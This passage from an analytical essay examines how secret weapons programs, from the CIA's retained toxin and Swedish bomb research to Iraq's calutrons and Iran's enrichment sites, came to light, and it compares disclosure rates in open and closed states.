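William Colby, who was running the CIA by 1975, blamed a middle-ranking branch chief. He testified that the man had kept the toxin because it was so difficult to make and had not told his immediate superior. The branch chief's boss had told him to have Fort Detrick destroy the CIA's materials, and he had passed on the instruction without mentioning the toxin. But Nathan Gordon, who had headed the branch, told the Church Committee that he had never heard of an order to destroy it from the director or the deputy director. Both accounts can be true if Gordon received the instruction without learning who had given it. The CIA's list showed 5.2 grams of the toxin at Fort Detrick, but about twice as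 much arrived in Washington, and Colby could not say where the rest had come from.

Colby had been asking CIA employees since 1973 to report past activities that might be questionable. In late April 1975 an informant told him about the arrangement with Fort Detrick. A search turned up the toxin on 20 May, and the CIA informed the White House and the chairmen of the four congressional committees that oversaw the agency. The Church Committee learned of the toxin in mid-June and held its public hearings three months later. Colby described the informant once as an officer with no direct connection to the project and once as the retired branch chief who had kept the toxin, so it is unclear whether the informant was reporting on other people or on himself.

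The informant gave the tip in answer to a question from the head of his own agency, so it was not a leak. About three officers were cleared over five years, which makes one disclosure in some fifteen worker-years. That rate is far higher than Dimona's, though it too rests on a single case. Vanunu went to prison for what he told a newspaper, and people unsurprisingly talk more readily when their director has asked them to. American law did not yet protect intelligence employees who took such information to Congress.

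Congress may have helped indirectly to uncover the toxin, though it did not find it. The Senate set up the Church Committee (1976) on 27 January 1975, three months before the tip. Colby had already requested information by then, but the Senate investigation gave him and his staff a new reason to examine old projects closely. Colby told the senators that outside supervision stimulates internal supervision. Church was less impressed and said the case had come to light only by chance.

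Earlier Congresses had shown little curiosity. Charles Senseney, an army engineer who had worked on poison dart launchers at Fort Detrick, testified that many members of Congress had seen such devices on display. Charles Mathias, a Republican on the committee, remembered colleagues who had not wanted to know what the intelligence agencies were doing, and he called this a dereliction of duty.

Church also said that keeping the toxin had broken an international commitment. This is doubtful, at least under treaty law, because the Biological Weapons Convention gave its members nine months from March 1975 to destroy their stocks, and the CIA found the toxin seven months before that deadline. Keeping it had clearly violated the president's orders, though, and neither the president nor Congress knew about it for five years.

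### The American biodefense projects of 2001

The Senate and the House set up permanent intelligence committees within two years of the Church hearings, so by the late 1990s officials could report a secret project to a committee in Congress. Officials began several secret projects on germ weapons under President Clinton. *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits*, a New York Times article by Miller, Engelberg and Broad (2001), made them public on 4 September 2001.

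Brugger (2001), in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*, describes three projects:

- The Defense Department built a small germ factory in Nevada from parts that anyone could buy. It wanted to show how easily others could do the same, and to learn whether such a plant gives off signs that would identify it. The department said the plant had made only harmless substitutes for germs.
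- The CIA built and tested a model of a Soviet-designed germ bomb, after it had tried and failed to buy a real one. Intelligence officials said the model had no fuse and could not have worked as a weapon.
- The Defense Department planned to make a modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had reported making, so that it could test the American vaccine. It had asked Russia for a sample and had not received one. It had not started work on its own version.

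The government said all of this was legal because its purpose was defensive. Victoria Clarke, the Pentagon spokeswoman, said at a briefing reproduced in FAS's *September 2001 News* (2001) that the convention allowed small quantities of an agent for studying how to protect people against it. This is a fair reading of the convention's rule on germs and toxins, which bans types and quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification. But a separate rule bans weapons and equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes, and it has no exception for protection. That made the bomb the hardest project to defend, because the government had to argue that a model built for study, without a fuse, was not designed for hostile purposes.

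Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the government's arms control agency, called the official reading of the treaty a "gross misrepresentation". Rosenberg, a biologist who led an expert group on biological weapons, also wrote in a commentary, *US GE weapons offensive* (2001), that the projects raised questions about American compliance.

White House officials said the appropriate congressional committees had known about the program, according to Infection Control Today's *US Government Admits to Defensive Germ Research* (2001). Clarke spoke of "appropriate congressional briefings". Neither statement specifies which members attended or what they were told about the bomb. Clarke also said that work on the anthrax strain would wait until briefings to Congress were complete, so Congress had apparently not been told everything about that project. If committee members knew about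 the other two projects, they either thought them lawful or kept their objections private. Secret briefings may restrain a program, but they do not give foreign governments any information about it.

Some officials who talked to the Times thought the work tested the limits of the treaty, so the disclosure was partly a warning. It may also have been partly authorized. A reporter at Clarke's briefing said that the Times and ABC News had toured the Nevada laboratory, which they could hardly have done without permission. The White House confirmed the program the same day (RFE/RL 2001).

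Exposure had little effect. Brugger found that European governments said nothing in public, although they had strongly supported the convention's proposed enforcement plan, which Washington had rejected that summer. One European official worried that other countries would now find it easier to describe their own weapons work as defensive. The attacks of 11 September came a week after the article and probably drowned out much of the criticism. James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the convention and had testified to the Church Committee about the toxin, told Brugger that an arguable violation rarely becomes a big issue unless some party has other reasons to make it one.

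### Sweden's protection research

Sweden seriously considered building nuclear weapons after 1945, and Swedes debated the question publicly in the 1950s. A history published by SKI, the country's nuclear inspectorate, covers studies by the military research institute, FOA, in 1955 and 1957, and parliament's decision soon afterward to allow "protection research". The sources disagree on exactly when the limits began. The Los Angeles Times' *Sweden Launches Probe of Nuclear Weapons Report* refers to a moratorium parliament imposed in 1957. *Swedish nuclear weapons program*, an online encyclopedia article whose dates are a little muddled, says the government banned research and development of nuclear weapons in 1958 but let FOA keep studying how to defend against them.

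FOA had drafted two research plans. The S-program, named after the Swedish word for protection, was about defending the country against a nuclear attack. The L-program, named after the word for an explosive charge, was about designing a bomb. According to the same encyclopedia article, a working group of the governing Social Democrats produced a report that let the S-program continue and moved it closer to the L-program. The party's leaders adopted the group's position in December 1959, and the government gave FOA its instructions the following June.

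Research on protection against nuclear weapons overlaps a good deal with research on building them. People planning shelters and air defenses need to know what sort of bomb an enemy might use, how plutonium behaves when explosives compress it and how much energy it would release. A bomb designer needs the same knowledge. Sweden therefore had less need for a misleading budget heading like "expediting production", because "protection research" accurately described at least part of the work. Members of parliament who approved it could not easily tell how far the work went toward designing a bomb.

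In "Build a Bomb!", published in the technical magazine Ny Teknik on 25 April 1985, Christer Larsson reported that Sweden had worked on developing nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1972 without the knowledge of parliament or the public (Larsson 1985, English translation in *History of the Swedish Atom Bomb*). Only a few technicians, officers and politicians close to Tage Erlander, the prime minister for most of that time, knew about the work. Ny Teknik also reported secret plans to make ten bombs a year, each as powerful as the one that destroyed Nagasaki.

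The government called reports that Sweden had nuclear weapons "utterly false". FOA confirmed that it had carried out ten explosions involving plutonium in 1972, but said they had tested how ordinary explosives affected the metal and had caused no nuclear explosion. It said the government had approved the tests as research into protection. The defense minister, Anders Thunborg, asked Olof Forssberg, the ministry's senior legal expert, to investigate. Forssberg was not an ideal judge, because he worked for the ministry whose research was in question. His inquiry ended in 1987 without finding that the researchers had defied parliament.

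The two sides disagreed more about what the limits allowed than about what FOA had done. Larsson's charge that the military defied the government looks weak, because the government gave FOA its instructions and, by his own account, some politicians knew. His claim that parliament was kept uninformed is stronger. Ministers may well have stayed within the wording of the limits while letting parliament think the research was narrower than it was.

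Ny Teknik's article appeared about 27 years after the limits and 13 years after the work ended, so there was nothing left to stop. It mainly affected the historical record. Around 2000, Sweden was preparing for a new agreement under which the International Atomic Energy Agency would examine all its nuclear activities, and SKI asked Thomas Jonter, a historian at Uppsala University, to investigate the old weapons research first. The resulting work includes *Nuclear weapons research in Sweden* (Jonter, 2002), which examines how civilian and military researchers cooperated. Arms Control Wonk (2009) still described the program as little known outside Sweden.

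### What legislators found by themselves

| Program | Time hidden from the public | Who disclosed it | What legislators are known to have found first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manhattan Project | Almost 4 years | President Truman | Its size and cost, but not its purpose |
| CIA toxin | About 5½ years | The Church Committee, after a tip inside the CIA | Nothing |
| Biodefense projects | A few years | New York Times | Nothing, though officials say they briefed committees |
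| Swedish nuclear research | About 27 years | Ny Teknik | Nothing |

Neither the House, the Senate nor the Swedish parliament worked out the purpose of a secret program on its own. Engel came closest, and he was investigating the largest of the four programs. Legislators are good at noticing large expenses, so they have a fair chance of suspecting a program that costs billions but very little chance of noticing one that costs $75,000 a year. Foreign governments learned even less from the legislatures. The members who knew about the bomb kept quiet, and those who suspected something complained in private, so a Soviet official who read the 1944 debate on military spending would have learned nothing about the bomb.

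The four programs ran in secret for a combined total of about 40 years without a legislature discovering what the work was for. If legislatures made such discoveries at a rate of 0.02 per year, as in the invented example at the start, the chance of none in 40 years would be exp(−0.8), or 45%. At 0.1 per year, it would be under 2%. The record therefore fits a rate of 0.02, or zero, much better than a high rate.

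These cases probably make legislatures look worse than they are, because the cases are known as examples of governments hiding programs from legislators. If a committee hears about a doubtful project at the planning stage and refuses to fund it, there is no scandal and usually no public record. Officials may also drop an idea because they expect a committee to ask about it.

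## Iraq and Iran: closed states exposed from outside

Neither Saddam Hussein's Iraq nor Iran let its parliament or press investigate secret weapons sites. Iraqi officials therefore had no need to hide their work from legislators, and Iranian officials had little need, while American and Swedish officials had to hide their projects from legislators who could ask questions. Nearly everything outsiders learned about the Iraqi and Iranian programs came from defectors, exiles, spies, satellites and inspectors. Unlike Israel and India, both countries had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) were visiting them while they hid parts of their programs.

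### An enrichment program next door to the inspectors

In June 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor at Tuwaitha, a research center south of Baghdad. Iraq then began to enrich uranium in secret. Natural uranium is more than 99% uranium-238, and a bomb needs mostly uranium-235, which is slightly lighter. The Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile* says Iraq's main effort, from 1982, used electromagnetic separation. A machine called a calutron charges uranium atoms and sends them past powerful magnets. The magnets bend the paths of the lighter atoms more sharply, so the two kinds land in different collectors. One pass separates them only partly, so Iraq planned several stages to reach 93% uranium-235.

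Jay Davis and David Kay estimated in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992) that the whole nuclear effort employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and may have cost $5–10 billion over ten years. They thought Iraq had been 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. Kay had led several of the postwar inspections.

The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* calls the calutron program the biggest shock of the postwar inspections. Much of the research had gone on at Tuwaitha, which IAEA inspectors had visited about twice a year throughout the 1980s. They missed it because, under the rules of the time, their job was to make announced visits and check that the nuclear material a state had declared, such as reactor fuel, was still where it should be. The agency could formally demand a special inspection elsewhere, but it would have needed a reason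 to ask about a particular building, and no government had given it one.

American intelligence was not looking for calutrons. The United States had used them at Oak Ridge and found them slow and inefficient. According to a 1991 press report, the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*, analysts therefore discounted the possibility that Iraq would choose them.

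The first hint may have come by accident. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq held Westerners hostage at sites it expected to be bombed. In 1991, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists quoted an American official as saying that particles removed from hostages released in December 1990 had pointed to calutrons. Much better information came after Iraq's defeat in February 1991, when at least three Iraqi officials with detailed knowledge of the program fled to allied intelligence services. The first to flee, an engineer, reported that large parts of the program had escaped the bombing and that electromagnetic equipment was ready to start producing bomb-grade uranium.

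The ceasefire terms gave UN and IAEA inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq without notice. The IAEA's account of its first mission, in May 1991, describes a devastated Tuwaitha with every important building hit in the center. The bombers had been extremely accurate against the buildings they knew of. Samples from the site then showed undeclared uranium. In late June, a team following up intelligence photographed trucks rushing calutron parts out of a base near Fallujah while Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads. Iraq admitted to the calutrons in July. In September, inspectors found files on bomb design in a Baghdad office building. When they refused to return the papers, Iraqi forces held them in the parking lot for four days.

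No insider is publicly known to have disclosed the calutrons during the roughly nine years that Iraq hid an industrial program. This is only limited evidence that Iraq was good at preventing leaks. If the staff averaged half its peak size, they put in about 120,000 worker-years. At Dimona's rate of one whistleblower per 70,000 worker-years, Iraq would be expected to have one or two, with about an 18% chance of none. The three defections within months of the defeat are more informative. Some people in the program were evidently willing to talk, and did so once the state was weak enough for them to get out.

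### Hussein Kamel

In August 1995, Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons industries, fled to Jordan. Iraqi officials assumed he would reveal everything, so they hurried to disclose it first. They led UN inspectors to boxes containing hundreds of thousands of pages of documents at Kamel's chicken farm and blamed him for hiding them.

In July 1995, Iraq admitted making biological agents, but only after inspectors used foreign suppliers' records to show that it had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use. Later that year, it admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with the agents.

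Iraq also admitted to a crash program. According to a 1995 IAEA paper, it had planned to recover highly enriched uranium from its research reactor fuel, which inspectors had been counting, and turn the uranium into metal by April 1991. Iraq meant to take the fuel after the inspectors' November 1990 visit, leaving it several months before the next count. The work was behind schedule when air raids stopped it in January 1991. Iraq also admitted that its centrifuge work had taken place at Rashdiya, in Baghdad's northern suburbs, as the IAEA had long believed.

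Kamel told Rolf Ekeus, the head of the UN inspectors, that Iraq, on his orders, had destroyed all its banned weapons after the 1991 war. The UN kept the interview confidential, and it did not become public until early 2003. Kamel had returned to Iraq in February 1996 with a promise of pardon, and armed relatives had killed him within days.

People who already distrusted Iraq cited only the part of Kamel's account that supported their view. Before the invasion, Patrick Clawson of the Washington Institute, a research group, correctly cited the defection as proof that Iraq could hide weapons programs from inspectors. In August 2002 Vice President Dick Cheney said that defectors, including Kamel, had shown that Saddam had resumed his pursuit of nuclear weapons, but Kamel had left Iraq seven years earlier and had said that the program was over.

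### The estimates of 2002

UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and stayed away for almost four years. American analysts lost their best source and had little to replace it. In October 2002, most American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear program, and would probably have a bomb within the decade if nobody stopped it.

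The judgment that Iraq had revived its nuclear program rested heavily on aluminum tubes it had tried to buy. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges. Specialists at the Department of Energy, who knew more about centrifuges, thought they were for artillery rockets, and the State Department's intelligence bureau rejected the claim that the program had revived. Much of the judgment about biological weapons rested on an Iraqi refugee in Germany, code-named Curveball, who described germ factories on trucks. He had an asylum claim to support, and he later admitted making the factories up. Analysts had few ways to check his story because Iraq was so closed. In an open country, reporters, rivals and former colleagues could have contradicted him.

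Many commentators took the lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding weapons. A former UN inspector wrote in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, that the lack of finds after 1995 "really meant they were hiding things better". He also wrote that the inspectors had used up their good intelligence and that fewer defectors were arriving, but both facts fit an innocent explanation just as well. Project Syndicate's *Inspecting Iraq*, from late 2002, correctly predicted that the declaration Iraq owed the UN in December would describe everything except the actual weapons, but this was because Iraq had none.

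UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and made hundreds of visits. In early March 2003 the IAEA's director told the Security Council that he had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program. Critics distrusted the inspectors. Tierney's *Delegation Success and Policy Failure* (2008) lists press attacks on Hans Blix, who led the UN team, including one from 2004 that called him a liar. The invasion began on 20 March 2003.

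The United States then sent the Iraq Survey Group, a team of more than a thousand people, to find the weapons. It could enter any site, read captured files and question prisoners. Its final report, in autumn 2004, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons the same year. The group found only a small number of old shells. The report also concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended. This second finding is weaker because it relied mostly on what prisoners said, and the group found no written plan.

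Before the war, Charles Duelfer, who ran the group by then, had argued in *The Inevitable Failure of Inspections in Iraq* that inspectors could not disarm Saddam. His own search showed that inspections, together with sanctions and bombing, had largely disarmed him. The main finding is more believable because it contradicted Duelfer's earlier view.

### Why Iraq could not clear itself

In the summer of 1991, Saddam Hussein ordered the destruction of weapons that he had just left out of a declaration to the UN, according to the security website War on the Rocks. Destroying them quietly was a way to comply without admitting that the declaration was false. But Iraq did not keep the documents that could have proved the destruction, so Saddam could not show that the weapons were gone.

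In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) explains that from 1991 to 2003, Iraq's leaders could either reveal more or keep denying each time inspectors asked about past weapons programs. New revelations made it unlikely that the UN would lift sanctions, since they proved that Iraq had lied and suggested that it was still lying. Continued denial also kept the sanctions in place. For example, Iraq's confessions in 1995 were the fullest account it had yet given, but they convinced inspectors and American leaders that there was more to find.

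Braut-Hegghammer adds that Saddam's officials did not reliably follow his orders, which economists call a principal-agent problem. Her research on the last months before the invasion, presented in a talk at Oxford, describes disagreements inside the Iraqi state about what to disclose, at a time when any new admission would have strengthened the case for war. An official who had spent years hiding documents on orders could not be sure that an order to hand them over was sincere, or that he would survive obeying it.

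In February 2003, Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, played the Security Council an intercept in which one Iraqi officer told another to remove a reference to nerve agents from radio instructions. Powell presented it as evidence of concealment. Historians who later worked from captured Iraqi records concluded that Baghdad was trying to make sure no embarrassing trace of its old programs remained, which would have sounded much the same to an outside listener.

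Iraqi fear of espionage made all of this worse. In another talk, Braut-Hegghammer (2023) says officials worried that foreign intelligence services would place people among the inspectors or use their equipment to listen in. They were right to worry, since press reports in 1999 revealed that American intelligence had used the UN inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. The units that guarded Saddam also handled the inspectors, so they saw a demand to search a palace as a threat to his life.

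One rival explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons, and he said something like this to an American interrogator after his capture. Braut-Hegghammer's account does not depend on such a bluff. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter in a book on coercion, puts more of the blame on Washington, arguing that the main obstacle to full disclosure was convincing Baghdad that anyone would ever lift the sanctions. There is good evidence for this. In 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the idea that giving up the weapons would be enough, and in 1998 Congress made Saddam's removal official policy. This explanation and Braut-Hegghammer's can both be right, but they imply different remedies. A believable American promise to lift the sanctions would have given Saddam a reason to tell the truth, but it would not have given his frightened subordinates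 a reason to tell him or the inspectors everything they knew.

South Africa's case suggests that a state can account credibly for a past secret weapons program. It built six nuclear weapons in secret, dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and admitted this in 1993. It too had destroyed many of its documents, but it opened its sites, production records and staff to the IAEA, which found no reason to doubt its account. It also helped that most foreign governments wanted to believe South Africa.

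How much Iraq's failure hurt it depends on why the United States invaded. The historian Joseph Stieb's *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides scholars into a security school, which emphasizes fear of Iraqi weapons and terrorism, and a hegemony school, which thinks Washington mainly wanted to preserve and extend its power. If the hegemony school is right, a perfect declaration might not have saved Saddam, though it would have made the war much harder to win support for.

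### Natanz and the exiles

On 14 August 2002 Alireza Jafarzadeh, a spokesman for an Iranian exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI), told a press conference in Washington that Iran was secretly building nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak through front companies. Gerami and Goldschmidt (2012) write in *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002–2006* that his disclosure set off one of the most intensive inspections in the agency's history. Natanz turned out to be a uranium enrichment plant with underground halls for tens of thousands of centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. Arak was a heavy water site.

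*Remarks by Alireza Jafarzadeh on New Information on Top Secret Projects* (2002) attributes the information to research by an NCRI committee and to the People's Mojahedin, the militant organization behind the NCRI. Jafarzadeh said the Mojahedin had a command inside Iran. Arms Control Wonk (2006) disputed this account, arguing that the United States already knew about Natanz, had watched Iran dig two enormous holes there and had told the IAEA, and that somebody then leaked the story to the NCRI. Arms Control Wonk (2007) cites the journalist Mark Hibbs, who reported in December 2002 that American intelligence had suspected both sites for about a year, based on satellite images and purchasing records, and had given the IAEA their exact coordinates in mid-2002.

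The leaker may have been Israeli. The Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran* says this is widely believed. A 2025 ProPublica investigation drew on interviews with ten present and former Israeli intelligence officials. According to Daily Alert's summary of it, *Israel Secretly Recruited Iranian Dissidents to Attack Their Country*, the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, discovered Natanz in 2000 and tipped off a dissident group. Intelligence officers like to take credit, so the officials' account isn't conclusive. But the exiles misidentified the purpose of Natanz, a mistake they were more likely to make if they were repeating a tip than if they had a source at the plant.

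If a foreign service did supply the information, the exiles allowed it to make the accusation public without revealing how it knew. The IAEA had the coordinates weeks before the press conference, but the publicity made it much harder for Iran to delay the inspectors, who visited Natanz the following February.

Exiles are an unreliable substitute for a free press, because they want to bring down the government they report on. In 2007 American intelligence judged that Iran had halted its weapons work in 2003. According to JTA, the exile group NCRI replied that Iran had restarted the work in 2004 and was feeding false information to Western agencies. In 2013 the group announced another secret underground site, and Ynetnews' *Exiled dissidents* noted that analysts thought its record mixed and its motives political. An inaccurate newspaper can lose readers to a more accurate rival, but the NCRI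 had few rivals with better access.

Whether building Natanz broke any rule is less clear than most accounts suggest. The treaty allows enrichment, and Iran's version of the inspection rules did not require it to report a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Inspectors found clearer violations when they followed up on Natanz, such as uranium imported in 1991 and experiments that Iran had never declared. Iran had started work on centrifuges in 1985 and bought designs from the Pakistani network that later supplied Libya. It therefore hid small workshops for about 17 years, while foreign agencies found the large plant within a year or two after digging began.

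### Fordow and the archive

Iran took more care to hide its next plant, Fordow, which it built inside a mountain on a military base near Qom. On 25 September 2009 the American, British and French leaders revealed the plant together at a summit in Pittsburgh. Iran had written to the IAEA four days earlier, apparently because it had learned that the plant had been discovered. Western agencies had watched the site for several years without saying so publicly while they built their case.

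Fordow had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, far too few to fuel a power station but enough to make material for about one bomb a year. Iran said the plant was a reserve in case Natanz was bombed, a worry that had some basis. It also said that it had accepted a stricter rule requiring it to report a plant as soon as it decided to build, but had gone back to the old 180-day rule in 2007. The IAEA replied that a state cannot make that change on its own. Foreign spies exposed the plant about two years before it began enriching uranium, doing what the common claim expects reporters to do.

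On the last night of January 2018, Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took about half a ton of papers and discs on Iran's past weapons work. Indian officials had destroyed their notes, but Iran had collected its records in one place, which kept them from the Iranian public but did not protect them from the Mossad. Alhurra's *How Mossad's 'Foreign Legion' Breached Iran's Nuclear Program* says the documents prompted the United States to leave the 2015 nuclear agreement in May 2018. President Trump had been promising to leave since his election campaign, so the documents more likely gave him a justification.

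Most of the archive concerned work done before the end of 2003, and the IAEA had already concluded in 2015 that Iran ran a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003. The archive was more useful for showing inspectors where to look. They followed it and other Israeli leads to three undeclared sites, where they took samples and found traces of processed uranium, which Iran never explained to the agency's satisfaction. Those sites were the main reason the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June 2025.

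### What outsiders know since June 2025

Israel attacked Iran the next day. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and by the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety.

Outside knowledge of Iran's program had already been shrinking. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider rights and that the IAEA introduced in 1997 because of its failure in Iraq. In June 2022 Iran removed cameras and other monitoring equipment installed under the 2015 agreement. The IAEA (2025) said it could not restore its lost record of Iran's centrifuge production.

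The agency still knew a great deal about the uranium Iran had when the strikes began. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (4 June 2026) puts the stock enriched to 60% at 440.9 kilograms, of which the agency had verified 432.9. According to CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile*, that is enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriches it further. But a year after the strikes, the agency said it could provide no information on the size, composition or whereabouts of any of Iran's enriched uranium.

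Under an arrangement made in Cairo in September 2025, and for a few months after Iran cancelled it in November, inspectors returned to most of the unbombed sites but none of the bombed ones. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), dated 27 February, had to rely on commercial satellite images of the bombed sites. These showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of its 60% uranium, and activity at Natanz and Fordow whose purpose the agency could not determine. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, and inspectors have since seen only the Bushehr power station.

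Iran told the IAEA on 12 June 2025 that it had a new enrichment facility at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, but the first Israeli strikes stopped them. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access*, reports that in November 2026 the agency had still not confirmed the facility's exact location, though diplomats suspected it was in the Isfahan tunnels.

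Before June 2025, IAEA inspectors were at Iranian sites almost every day. By mid-November 2026, the agency had not checked Iran's highly enriched uranium for 17 months, though it aims to check such material often enough to notice within a month if a bomb's worth goes missing. In a confidential report that month, the agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

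The strikes probably delayed an Iranian bomb, but they also made it harder to know how close Iran is to building one. Iran told the IAEA in February that normal inspections were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" under threat of attack. In September the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Iran's excuse is convenient but has some basis, since inspectors' reports describe sites that an attacker may later want to bomb.

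American and Israeli intelligence may know much more than the IAEA does. ProPublica's *Israel Secretly Recruited Iranian Dissidents to Attack Their Country From Within* reports that about 70 commandos, Iranians and others from the region, attacked air defenses inside Iran at the start of the June 2025 war. Israeli officials said the Iranian government's unpopularity made agents easier to recruit. Some wanted revenge on the government, and others wanted cash, medical care for relatives or a place at a foreign university. The United States now offers $20 million and possible relocation to anyone with information about Iran's nuclear work. Given the size of the reward, American intelligence probably still has gaps. Iran objected that the reward could tempt IAEA inspectors to spy, and Iraq had also feared spying by inspectors.

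### What a closed state's silence is worth

Spies, exiles and inspectors took the place of a free press in Iran, and they found its two big plants before either could produce anything useful for a bomb. They did not uncover Iraq's program until after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The difference is partly technical, because Iraq used a method nobody expected, while Iran's plants required very large excavations that were hard to hide. Outsiders also searched harder for secret programs after 1991.

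These substitutes are harder to obtain than published news, and most have to be obtained again each time. Agents want money or a new life. Exiles want a change of government, and some defectors tell their hosts what the hosts want to hear. Inspectors need either the consent of the state they inspect or military backing, and they lose access when that consent or backing ends. Israel's raid on Iran's nuclear archive gave inspectors years of work, but the attacks that followed their findings ended their access.

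It means little when nothing leaks from a closed state. Iraq's press published nothing about nuclear weapons in 1988, when there was a large program, or in 2002, when there was none. Such silence is weak evidence that a state has no program, and its strength depends on how often a state with a program would have been caught by then. It was never evidence that Iraq had a program, though many people treated it that way before the invasion. Hundreds of inspections that find nothing are stronger evidence, because inspectors free to choose their sites would have had a fair chance of finding a large program.

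Iran may now be in Iraq's position. In October 2026 the IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, said he had seen no sign that Iran was repairing or rebuilding its damaged plants, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. If Iran has left its uranium under the rubble, it can convince others of that only by letting inspectors in, which it says it won't do until the war has ended for good.

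## What the cases and the statistical studies show together

The table compares the programs described so far. Years are counted from the start of the secret work, so the Soviet figures are about two years higher than those given earlier, which were counted from the treaty. Suspicion and proof are those of the foreign government with the most reason to look. India's 1998 tests are left out because its ability to build a bomb was no longer a secret.

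| Program and start | Regime | People | Years to suspicion | Years to proof | Years to public exposure | What exposed it | Did it stop? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German air force, 1922 | Open until 1933 | 300 at Lipetsk in 1931 | 0 | Disputed | 4 | Company leak, foreign reporter, deputy | No |
| Manhattan Project, 1941 | Open | 129,000 | 0 | Under 4 | 4 | Spies, then the president | No |
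| Israel's Dimona, 1957 | Open | 2,700 | 3 | 3 for the reactor | 3 for the reactor, 29 for the plutonium plant | Contractors and visitors, then a whistleblower | No |
| Swedish bomb research, 1958 | Open | Not known | Not known | Not known | 27 | Magazine | Ended in 1972, before exposure |
| CIA toxin, 1970 | Open | 2 or 3 | None known | None known | 5½ | Tip inside the CIA, then the Senate | Yes |
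| India's first device, 1972 | Open | 75 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Its own test | No |
| Soviet biological weapons, 1973 | Closed | 65,000 | 7 | 16 | 19 | Accident, then a defector | Officially |
| Iraqi calutrons, 1982 | Closed | 27,000 in the whole nuclear effort | 8 | 9 | 9 | Defectors and inspectors | Yes, after a war |
| Iranian centrifuges, 1985 | Closed | Not known | 16 | 18 | 17 | Foreign intelligence, exiles | No |
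| American biodefense, late 1990s | Open | Not known | None known | None known | About 3 | Officials who talked to a newspaper | No |

In the table, the median program became public after four years in the open states and after 17 in the closed ones. This gap is weaker evidence for the common claim than it appears, because the Manhattan Project and India's device became public only when the government set off a bomb. Their short times reflect how long each government needed secrecy, and each might have kept the secret for much longer.

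A fairer comparison counts only the exposures that the government did not choose and divides them by the total years of hiding. Yeltsin's admission counts as one of these exposures because Pasechnik had already given the secret to the British. On this count, open states had five exposures in about 48 years, or 0.10 a year, and closed states had three in 45 years, or 0.07 a year. With so few cases, a standard 95% interval for the ratio of the open states' rate to the closed states' rate runs from about 0.4 to 6.5. The public could therefore learn of closed states' programs more than twice as fast as open states', or of open states' programs six times as fast as closed states'. The ratio also depends on whether Israel's real secret was the reactor or the plutonium plant that Vanunu photographed. If it was the plant, the open states' total rises to about 75 years and the two rates are equal.

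The date a rival obtained proof would be a better test of secrecy than the date of public exposure, but the archives record it for only a few of the open states. American officials had photographs of the Dimona reactor after three years, and the Soviet Union had informants at Los Alamos in less than four. The closed states kept proof from their rivals for nine to 18 years. That favors the common claim that closed states hide programs longer, though the result again depends on when each program is considered to have begun. If Iran's began with the digging at Natanz and not with its first small workshops, Iran hid its program no longer than Israel did.

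The cases agree more closely on other points. No legislature worked out the purpose of a secret program without help. Insiders, or people who had dealt with them, supplied important evidence about all four programs that employed more than 1,000 people. Exposure by itself ended only the CIA's toxin stock, the smallest item in the table.

### The countries that had to hide

Vipin Narang, a political scientist at MIT, studied many more countries in his book *Seeking the Bomb*. MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear* reports his finding that at least 29 countries made some effort toward nuclear weapons, 19 tried to build them, and 10 succeeded. Narang sorts the countries by strategy. "Sprinters" were powerful enough to build a bomb without outside help. "Hedgers" kept the option open but stopped short. Some countries built a bomb under the protection of a large ally, which Narang calls "sheltered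 pursuit". The rest were "hiders". NDU Press (2024), reviewing the book, calls hiding a high-risk strategy but the only one available to pariah states and to countries such as Taiwan and South Korea.

Other governments discovered most hidden weapons programs before they were finished, including those of Iraq and of Libya, which gave up its program in 2003. Syria built an above-ground reactor to a North Korean design, and Israeli jets bombed it in 2007. Narang thinks Syria was within weeks of completing it. Taiwan's program ended because Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at its nuclear research institute, had been working for the CIA. He defected to the United States in January 1988, and Washington then made Taiwan shut the program down.

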